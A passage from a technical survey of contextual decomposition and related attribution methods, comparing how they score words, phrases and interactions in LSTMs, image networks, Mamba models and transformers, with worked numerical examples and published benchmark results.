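The plus unit's bias opens its gate by default. With 0.8 in focus, the original rule counts that default opening as inside and the closing by the flag as outside, so 0.8 gets a positive score. The minus unit adds nothing to the score because the flag, which is outside the focus, opens its gate. The whole reversal appears in the interaction. CD describes this network correctly but would fail the subtraction test, which both Jumelet and colleagues' rule and LRP would pass.

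This explains only part of the published result. CD's average correlations do have the same sign for both numbers, but they are weak and vary widely between networks. CD also gave about half of the score to numbers irrelevant to the answer, which is hard to defend under any definition of a contribution.

Saturation could account for some of this. Suppose a gate has a bias of −15, and the phrase and the rest of the sentence each add 10. The phrase alone opens the gate to $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$, and the two together open it to $\sigma(5) = 0.993$. CD gives the phrase

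$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(-5) - \sigma(-15)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(5) - \sigma(-5)\big] = 0.497,$$

about 74 times what it does alone. The next multiplication then counts this as something the phrase did by itself. In the toy networks for "not good", the gates were far from saturation and the averaging hardly mattered.

In their later chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues report that LRP's scores on subtraction got worse when the networks had more memory cells. They suggest that these networks may also use their gates to store the numbers, and LRP assigns no relevance to gates.

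### Networks with weights set by hand

Even a network that subtracts perfectly may do so in an unexpected way. Hao (2020) avoided this uncertainty in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting every weight by hand. None of the five methods tested, including LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients, produced the expected scores on all four networks. Hao left testing CD for future work.

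CD's scores are easy to work out for the simplest network, which decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. It has one unit with all gates fully open. Each "a" adds 0.462 to the memory and each "b" subtracts 0.462, so the letters should get scores of roughly equal size, positive for "a" and negative for "b".

For "aabbb", the memory ends at −0.462. With one "a" in focus, the inside part is 0.462 and the outside part is −0.924, so the final tanh gives

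$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(0.462) + \tanh(-0.462) - \tanh(-0.924)\big) = 0.364.$$

With one "b" in focus, the outside part is zero and the score is $\tanh(-0.462) = -0.432$, so CD passes. LRP gives a nonzero score only to the last "b". The memory is exactly zero after "aabb", so LRP, which divides relevance in proportion to what each part added, gives none to the first four letters.

Order doesn't matter in this task either, so passing it is like passing the addition test. In Hao's next, harder task, the network must report whether certain letters occur in a certain order, such as an "a" anywhere before a "b". Hao built one network that counts letters and another that steps through the states of an automaton. The two networks give the same answer for every string, but the methods scored their inputs very differently. For "acb", LRP gave the "a" no credit in either network.

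Hao also removed the highest-scoring letters one at a time until the answer changed. On average, the best possible choice of letters would remove 42.7% of a string, and random choice removes 96.1%. LRP removed 64.3% on the counting network and 96.0% on the automaton, while occlusion removed 61.8% and 52.6%. A method can therefore look reliable on one network and useless on another that computes the same function, and users of a trained LSTM don't know which kind of network they have.

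#### A test for interactions

Jumelet and Zuidema designed a similar test for interaction scores. They trained LSTMs with 20 hidden units on artificial languages until the networks made no errors. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, whatever follows. The only interaction that matters is between those two symbols, so a good method should rank that pair highest.

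The result depended heavily on what replaced a missing symbol. Each method received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it always ranked the correct pair first. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 when zeros replaced the missing symbols and 1.00 when the replacements came from valid strings. On a language of nested brackets, its score rose from 0.56 to 1.00 when the other type of bracket, instead of zeros, replaced each missing bracket.

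Jumelet and Zuidema left CD out because they understood it to handle only unbroken phrases. That limit would not rule out testing CD on the first language, where the two symbols are adjacent. The test would be particularly useful for CD because CD needs no replacement symbols.

Results on artificial languages may not carry over to real text. When Jumelet and Zuidema tested a transformer that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, replacing words with zeros gave some of the best results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) checked several decomposition methods against annotations from a grammar parser and found that the quality of the explanations differed between model families, for reasons that remain unknown.

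### Deleting words

Deletion tests use real sentences and need no labels for individual words. If the scores are right, deleting the words that most support a class should lower the network's output for that class more than deleting other words.

Arras and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences that were at least ten words long. They removed the words with the highest scores for the true class from correctly classified sentences, and the words with the lowest scores for that class from misclassified ones. They then rescaled the changes in accuracy so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion, measured on probabilities, is 100.

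| Method | Highest-scoring words removed | Lowest-scoring words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, measured on logits | 96 | 50 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |

CD is nearly as good as occlusion and LRP at finding words that support the correct class, but worse at finding words that count against it. Occlusion has an advantage because it chooses words by nearly the same operation the test uses, so CD's 92 is a strong result.

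This is the best evidence that CD's word scores are useful on real text, but it only concerns their ranking. A method can rank the right words first and still get the sizes of their contributions wrong. Deleting one to three words also reveals little about phrases and interactions, which are the main reason to use CD.

Deletion tests are still used. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used one to choose an explanation method for networks that analyse individual cells, and LRP scored highest on every network. The main weakness is still that the network may not be able to handle incomplete input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. An ordinary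 LSTM for film reviews fails the second condition because its training didn't include reviews with missing words.

### Does the phrase's score depend on its context?

CD's inside part is supposed to contain what the phrase contributes by itself. If it did, the phrase would get the same score in any sentence. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) calls this property context independence and shows that CD lacks it.

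Their argument follows from the two-term formula for activation functions. The formula gives half its weight to the change the phrase makes when the outside input is already present, so the phrase's share can change with the other words even if its own input stays the same. In the saturated gate above, the phrase's share is 0.497 when the other words add 10 and 0.007 when they add nothing.

Context independence matters most for interaction scores. If the score of "good" already contains some effect of "not", subtracting that score removes part of the interaction between the two words.

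### Averaging over contexts

Jin and colleagues address this by averaging over many possible contexts. They train a language model on the same texts as the classifier and use it to rewrite the words around the phrase. In their experiments, they sampled 20 versions of each sentence, replacing the ten words nearest the phrase.

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) measures the effect of blanking the phrase in every version and takes the average:

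$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\hat{x} \in S}\big[s(\hat{x}) - s(\hat{x} \setminus p)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of rewritten sentences, $s$ is the logit, and $\hat{x} \setminus p$ is a rewritten sentence with padding in place of the phrase. The method works with any classifier. With 20 rewritten sentences, it needs 40 runs of the classifier per phrase.

In the toy network for "not good", blanking "good" changes the output by 0.231 when the word before it is "not" and by 0.506 when that word is blank. If the language model put "not" before "good" in one sample out of ten and a blank in the rest, the SOC score would be 0.478. If it put "not" there in half the samples, the score would be 0.368. SOC scores therefore depend on the language model as well as the classifier.

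Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It records the total input $h$ to each activation function while the LSTM reads the rewritten sentences. The phrase's share of the output, $\beta'$, is the average change that its part of the input, $\beta$, makes:

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S}\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big]$$

SCD treats the products of gates and content in the same way. If the two factors are $\beta_1 + \gamma_1$ and $\beta_2 + \gamma_2$, the phrase gets the average of

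$$(\beta_1 + \gamma_1)\odot(\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2 = \beta_1 \odot \beta_2 + \beta_1 \odot \gamma_2 + \gamma_1 \odot \beta_2.$$

The original CD rule excludes the last two terms, which are interactions with other words. SCD includes them but averages them over typical contexts, so the phrase's score contains its usual interactions instead of the ones in this sentence.

#### Results on LSTMs

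Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, and compared phrase scores with the treebank's human labels. They also included a simple baseline that feeds only the phrase to the network and uses the resulting logit as the phrase's score. The last row of the table shows the effect of blanking a phrase, averaged over real training sentences that contain it.

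| Method | Treebank, words | Treebank, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Feeding the phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| Average over training sentences | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.909 | 0.766 |

TACRED is a dataset for identifying relations between people and organisations in a text. SCD and SOC beat CD in every column. Even feeding the model the phrase alone, which takes one line of code and one ordinary run on a short text, beats CD on everything except TACRED. On the treebank, this baseline scored 0.680 for words against CD's 0.623, and 0.559 for phrases against CD's 0.473.

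CD scored 0.623 on Jin and colleagues' LSTM, which was not trained on the treebank's phrase labels. That is well below the 0.758 in the 2018 paper, so CD's performance evidently depends on the network. A modified version of CD, which Singh and colleagues designed to cover other kinds of networks, scored only 0.250 on the same treebank words.

The comparison also favours methods that average over contexts, because a linear coefficient is a kind of average over contexts. The last row supports this, since averaging over real training sentences gives the highest word correlation on all three datasets. This averaging does less well on phrases, because many long phrases never occur in the training data. The results show that SCD and SOC are better measures of a word's general sentiment, but not that they explain individual predictions better, although people did trust an LSTM's TACRED predictions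 more with SCD's explanations than with CD's.

### Is context independence a fair requirement?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns the task into a global explanation problem, one about a model's average behaviour. Arras and colleagues instead restrict their comparison to methods that use only the trained model and the sentence in question, because these are meant to reflect how the model treats that sentence, without averaging over other data.

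No method can fully pass both the subtraction test and the context-independence test. The subtraction test requires a method to give the second number a negative score because another number came before it, which a method can't do if it ignores what came before, as the context-independence test requires. CD falls between the two, since it excludes most effects of context at the gates but lets some back in through the activation functions.

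Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, found that such conflicts are common. They examined three popular criteria, including two that resemble tests in this section. Sufficiency measures whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much deleting them weakens it. If a review contains two words of strong praise and either is enough for a positive prediction, each word scores high on sufficiency but low on comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves the other in place. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They think the right criterion depends on what the explanation is meant to show about the model.

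By that standard, full context independence is a fair requirement if a CD score is meant to be what a phrase contributes wherever it appears. It is too strict for an explanation of one prediction, where a user may want to know what "good" did in this sentence. For interaction scores, a weaker requirement is reasonable: the score of one phrase shouldn't depend on the other phrase in the pair when the rest of the sentence stays the same. CD violates this too, but a user can measure by how much. Blanking "not" changes the score of "good" from 0.492 to 0.506. That difference of 0.014 is small compared with the interaction of −0.262. If it were as large, the interaction score would be unreliable.

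### Checks a user can run

The sum test described earlier catches many coding errors. A stricter check is to put the whole sentence in focus. The outside part should then be zero if the code counts the product of two bias shares as inside, as INK Lab's copy does.

The stop index, which sets where the phrase ends, is also worth checking. Arras and colleagues changed one line of the published code so that this index marks the first word after the phrase instead of the last word in it. The change improved CD's results in all their experiments.

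Hao's toy counting network is a convenient first test. For "aabbb", CD should give each "a" a score of 0.364 and each "b" a score of −0.432. The network with plus and minus units can then be used to check whether the code sorts cross-terms as intended. The second number should get a positive score under the original rule and a negative score under Jumelet and colleagues' rule.

Trying both orderings of the bias on real sentences is worthwhile because some of the results on grammatical number depended on the ordering.

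The last check is to blank out a phrase and measure the change in the logit. This change should be close to the CD score of the whole sentence minus the score of everything except the phrase. It shouldn't match the phrase's own CD score, because blanking the phrase also removes its interactions. For "good" in "not good", the difference in scores is 0.043 + 0.187 = 0.230, and blanking the word changes the output by 0.231. For "not", the two figures are −0.449 and −0.463. A large gap in a trained LSTM could mean that CD has divided a saturated activation badly or that the network behaves oddly when a word is missing. Trying several replacements for the missing words, such as padding, a full stop or samples from a language model, helps to tell these apart, because an odd reaction to one replacement usually disappears with another, while CD's figure stays the same.

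## Applying the split to other networks

CD carries an inside part and an outside part through a network, using a rule for each kind of layer. Each rule takes the two parts and returns two new ones that add up to the layer's actual output. The rules can be chained in any order, so extending CD to another network means writing rules for the layers an LSTM lacks. Singh and colleagues did this for image networks, and other researchers have since split the predictions of newer recurrent models and transformers.

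### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

In an image network, a patch of the image takes the place of the phrase. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. A convolutional layer does the same with a small set of weights that it reuses at every position in the image. The multiplication splits cleanly, but the bias has to go somewhere. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute size of what each part contributes. If the patch contributes $u_\beta = W\beta_{i-1}$ and the rest of the image $u_\gamma = W\gamma_{i-1}$, the new parts are

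$$\beta_i = u_\beta + \frac{|u_\beta|}{|u_\beta| + |u_\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma_i = u_\gamma + \frac{|u_\gamma|}{|u_\beta| + |u_\gamma|}\, b.$$

The calculation is separate for each entry. A unit that the patch cannot reach has $u_\beta = 0$, so the patch gets none of that unit's bias.

The activation function in these networks is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The LSTM rule would average over the two orders in which the parts can enter. Singh and colleagues instead apply ReLU to the inside part alone and give the outside part whatever remains:

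$$\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

This is the convention in which the phrase always enters before the outside inputs. Here is a layer of three units under both rules:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the patch | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| from the rest of the image | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| bias | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
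| inside part before ReLU | 1.2 | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| outside part before ReLU | 2.4 | −3.6 | 4.4 |
| **actual output** | 3.6 | 0 | 1.7 |
| inside part, ReLU on the patch alone | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0 |
| outside part, ReLU on the patch alone | 2.4 | −3.3 | 1.7 |
| inside part, averaging | 1.2 | 1.65 | −1.35 |
| outside part, averaging | 2.4 | −1.65 | 3.05 |

The rules agree on unit 1, where nothing is negative. The rest of the image switches unit 2 off, but the new rule still assigns the patch the 3.3 it would have produced by itself, and assigns −3.3 to the outside part. In unit 3, the patch weakens a response to the rest of the image. The new rule assigns the patch 0 for this, whereas averaging assigns it −1.35.

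Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. The rule finds the position where the total $\beta + \gamma$ is largest and takes both parts from there. If two positions hold (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9), the rule picks the second, whose total is 1.1, so the inside part is 0.2. It discards the patch's 0.5 at the first position because of what surrounds the patch, and no term in the result records this.

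#### Why the LSTM rules failed

Singh and colleagues first tried extending the LSTM rules directly. This did poorly on VGG-16, a deep network that classifies photographs, and gave extremely large scores to some areas that should not have influenced the prediction. Dividing the bias between the two parts made the maps of scores less noisy, and changing the ReLU rule removed the extreme values.

They show the improvement in example images but don't derive its cause. One possible cause, judging from the equations, is that averaging lets the rest of the image affect the inside part at every ReLU, so distortions can build up over many layers. Averaging also makes some inside parts negative, as in unit 3, although no real ReLU output is negative. If a later layer has large positive and negative weights whose effects nearly cancel on ordinary inputs, they may not cancel on inputs with mixed signs.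 With the new rule, the inside part stays close to what the network would compute from the patch on a blank background, which keeps it in a normal range.

Singh and colleagues report that the changes had little effect on their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits. But the modified rules did far worse than the original ones on Jin and colleagues' LSTM.

#### What the image scores revealed

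In one photograph that VGG-16 correctly labelled "puck", the hockey player's skates scored highly, as did the puck. The network could separate "puck" from the other leading classes only after the search had merged the two regions. This presumably reflects the training photographs, in which pucks and skates appear together.

Singh and colleagues also made tiny changes to images of digits that caused a network to misread them. They compared the order in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after each change. Across five kinds of attack, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when the scores came from occlusion. This stability does not quite show that the hierarchies are accurate, because a good explanation should reflect the change in the network's answer somewhere.

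A simulation with a known answer provides better evidence. In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) trained small ReLU networks on 500 artificial datasets. In each dataset, the strength of a single frequency in the input determined the class. CD failed to rank that frequency first in 0.4% of cases, while integrated gradients and two other methods failed in 3.6% to 4.2%. Because only one frequency was relevant, the test couldn't check interactions.

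### Recurrent models without a tanh between steps

Newer recurrent language models are in one respect much easier to split than an LSTM. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which update their memory by a linear rule. For one channel of the input, with a number $x_t$ for each token, the rule is

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + w_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = r_t \cdot h_t.$$

The vector $a_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, $w_t$ sets how the new token enters it, and $r_t$ sets how the memory produces the output. All three depend on the current input, so Mamba can retain information selectively. Every entry of $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 (*LongMamba*, 2025), so each step shrinks the existing memory.

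If we hold these vectors at the values they took for a particular sentence, the memory is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} a_k\Big) \odot w_j\, x_j$$

A state-space layer's memory has one term per token, so three tokens give three terms, compared with 7,564 in the full trace of an LSTM. Cell decomposition writes an LSTM's memory in almost the same form, but each of its terms already mixes in earlier words through the previous hidden state. Within a single state-space layer, $w_j$ and $x_j$ don't depend on the memory.

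*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) arranges these weights in a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. This matrix, called hidden attention, plays the same role as attention weights in a transformer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) derives similar matrices for other models of this type, including Griffin and RWKV.

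#### The interactions inside the weights

Holding the gates fixed doesn't remove their dependence on the words. In Mamba, $a_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$, where $A$ is negative and $\Delta_k$ is a positive number computed from the input at step $k$. The weight on token $j$ therefore contains the factor

$$\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} a_k = \exp\Big(A \sum_{k=j+1}^{T} \Delta_k\Big),$$

which depends on every token after $j$.

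Take a one-unit model reading "good but dull", with inputs of 1, 0 and −1. Every $w_t$ is 1. The memory keeps 0.9 of its value at most words but only 0.1 at "but". The final state is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 1 = 0.09 + 0 - 1 = -0.91.$$

The weighted sum assigns 0.09 to "good", 0 to "but" and −1 to "dull", for a total of −0.91. With an ordinary blank in place of "but", the state would be 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. "But" therefore changes the result by −0.72, and this effect appears only in the small weight on "good".

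Splitting the gate's value, as CD does, recovers the missing interaction. We can write the gate's 0.1 as a resting value of 0.9 plus −0.8 from "but". "Good" then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the pair "good" and "but" gets 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72.

Doing this for every token brings back the exponential growth. Each later token contributes either its resting value or its own share, so the term for token $j$ splits into $2^{T-j}$ terms. The whole sentence therefore has $2^T - 1$ terms, one for every non-empty set of tokens. The linear rule removes the extra computation needed to divide a tanh among many inputs, but the number of possible interactions is the same as in the merged trace of an LSTM.

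When layers are stacked, the second layer's input at the position of "good" already contains information about "not" from the first layer, so a weight on that position no longer applies to the word "good" alone.

#### The other parts of the block

A Mamba block also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, an activation function called SiLU, and a gate that multiplies the output. SiLU is $x\,\sigma(x)$, so Wolf and colleagues treat $\sigma(x)$ as another fixed factor, which makes the contributions add up exactly. This avoids the errors that Pitorro and Treviso measured when they applied SiLU to each token separately, but it does so by again moving an interaction into a weight.

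These parts matter in practice. In one test, Wolf and colleagues used the weights of an image version of Mamba to outline the main object in a photograph. The overlap with the correct outline was 62.5% with the whole block and 53.2% with the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the convolution reduced the overlap to 50.6%, while leaving out SiLU hardly changed it.

They also ran a deletion test, blacking out parts of images in order of relevance. Including the whole block improved the results in both orders. Average accuracy fell from 16.6% to 11.4% when the most relevant parts were blacked out first, and rose from 39.6% to 51.3% when the least relevant parts were blacked out first.

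#### Fixing the gates in a backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation can use the same idea. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) start from gradient times input and look for where the scores stop adding up to the output. In the recurrence, the discrepancy is exactly the part of the gradient that flows through $a_t$, $w_t$ and $r_t$, so treating these as constants removes it.

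To test each change, they deleted tokens in order of relevance, starting once with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the two results in the predicted class's logit. A larger gap is better. On film reviews the gap was 1.98 with all their changes, but 0.58 when the gradient could flow through the recurrence's gates. On photographs the figures were 4.72 and 0.14.

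This is strong evidence that a gradient is a bad way to credit these gates. It may still be right to give them some credit, since a method that split them as CD does might do even better.

For the gate on the block's output, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split the relevance equally between the gate and its content, and found that this worked better than sending all of it through one factor. In LSTMs, Arras and colleagues had found the opposite, with equal division barely better than chance, so a rule that works for gates in one architecture may work poorly in another.

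#### Copying and translation

Pitorro and Treviso compared the three approaches on two tasks where the right token is known. In the first, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so each output should depend on the corresponding token in the original. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the correct tokens, and a perfect score is 1. In the second, models translated German into English, and the error rate measures a method's disagreement with human judgements about which words correspond.

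| Method | Copying precision, Mamba-1 | Copying precision, Mamba-2 | Translation error, Mamba-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not applicable | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, single layer | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, traced to the output | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The single-layer version of LaTIM scores a token by the length of its contribution vector. LaTIM's contribution vectors are clearly better than hidden attention weights on both tasks. On the translation model, which has 370 million parameters, LaTIM's advantage over MambaLRP is small and depends on using the best layer, which an analyst might not be able to identify without the correct alignments. MambaLRP does much better than LaTIM when both methods combine all layers.

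### Transformers, one component at a time

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) objected that CD needs custom rules for each type of layer and might be difficult or impossible to use on attention-based networks. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues supplied the rules for attention in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), and used them to find circuits inside the network rather than to split a prediction between words.

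An attention head computes a query vector $q$ for the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position $j$ it can see. It compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights with softmax and outputs the weighted sum of the values. All of these vectors are linear functions of the head's input, so each splits into an inside and an outside part, with the bias divided as in an image network. The inside part then goes through the head by itself:

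$$
\begin{aligned}
s_j^{\beta} &= \beta_q \cdot \beta_{k_j} / \sqrt{d}\\
p^{\beta} &= \mathrm{softmax}(s^{\beta})\\
z^{\beta} &= \textstyle\sum_j p_j^{\beta}\, \beta_{v_j}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. At each stage, the outside part is the actual value minus the inside part.

The softmax step has a resting value, much like an LSTM's gate. If the inside part adds nothing to the queries and keys, its scores are all zero and softmax spreads the weight evenly across positions. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a position whose value is 2 and belongs entirely to the inside part, while the other values are zero. The head outputs 1.8. The inside part gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 of that if there are two positions, but only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 if there are 100, even though the head's output is the same.

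Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread. Hsu and colleagues give no rule for it in their paper. Pitorro and Treviso faced a similar step in Mamba-2 and held the scale at its actual value, so that normalisation multiplies every token's contribution by the same factor. This would work for a transformer too, though it leaves out the effect each token has on the scale.

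Hsu and colleagues also adjust the parts to prevent numerical problems. When the two parts have opposite signs, the method replaces one with zero and the other with their sum. The new parts still pass the sum test, but the original division is lost. This could also erase a suppression like the one in unit 2 above, where parts of 3.3 and −3.3 would both become zero.

#### Searching for circuits

The original CD starts with words. Hsu and colleagues instead start with an attention head inside the network, in order to find circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a particular task. The inside part is the head's activation minus its average over a set of reference sentences, and the outside part is the average. The search then works as follows:

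1. Split the output of each head and carry the two parts forward to the model's output.
2. Keep the heads with the largest effect on the task.
3. Look for earlier heads that strongly affect the ones just found, measured by the size of the inside part relative to the outside part.
4. Remove heads that the circuit doesn't need, and repeat from step 3 until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

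Each split costs about as much as one run of the model.

They tested this on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. The first was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the right name, the second was to complete a range of years with a later year, and the third was to predict a variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The first two tasks used GPT-2 small, and the third used a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers.

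The search recovered the manual circuits with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance and 100% means it ranked every head in the circuit above every other head. It took seconds, while ACDC, an established method that replaces activations and measures the effect, often took hours and was no more accurate. A gradient-based approximation took about as long as CD and was slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

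Agreement with a manual circuit is an imperfect standard, so Hsu and colleagues also ran the circuits with the other heads' activations replaced by averages. On the years task, the circuit was correct on 98.1% of examples, against 99.2% for the full model. On the Python task, it was correct on only 57% of the examples that the full model got right, and the manual circuit on 54%. The circuits contain only attention heads, and GPT-2's feed-forward layers stayed in place throughout.

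The results show that CD can quickly find important components in small transformers. They are weaker evidence for the division itself, since step 3 uses only the size of the inside part and ignores its sign. Ignoring the sign does help the search find heads that work against the right answer, which the other methods tended to miss.

### Training a network against its scores

CD scores can also serve as a training signal. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) adds a penalty to the usual training objective for scores that differ from what the user wants:

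$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_S) - \text{target}_S \rVert_1$$

Here $S$ runs over groups of inputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A target of zero penalizes the network for relying on that group. CD computes its scores in a forward pass, so training needs only first derivatives, whereas a penalty on gradients needs second derivatives, which take more time and memory.

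Singh, Ha and Yu describe a test on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour during training and the colours were inverted for testing. A network trained without the penalty learned the colours and classified 0.2% of the test digits correctly. The penalty lowered the scores of single pixels, because a single pixel shows colour but not shape. It raised accuracy to 31.0%, compared with 10% for both guessing and the better of two gradient-based penalties.

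The network still misclassified more than two thirds of the digits. A penalty on single pixels doesn't stop the network from using colour, because groups of pixels also show it.
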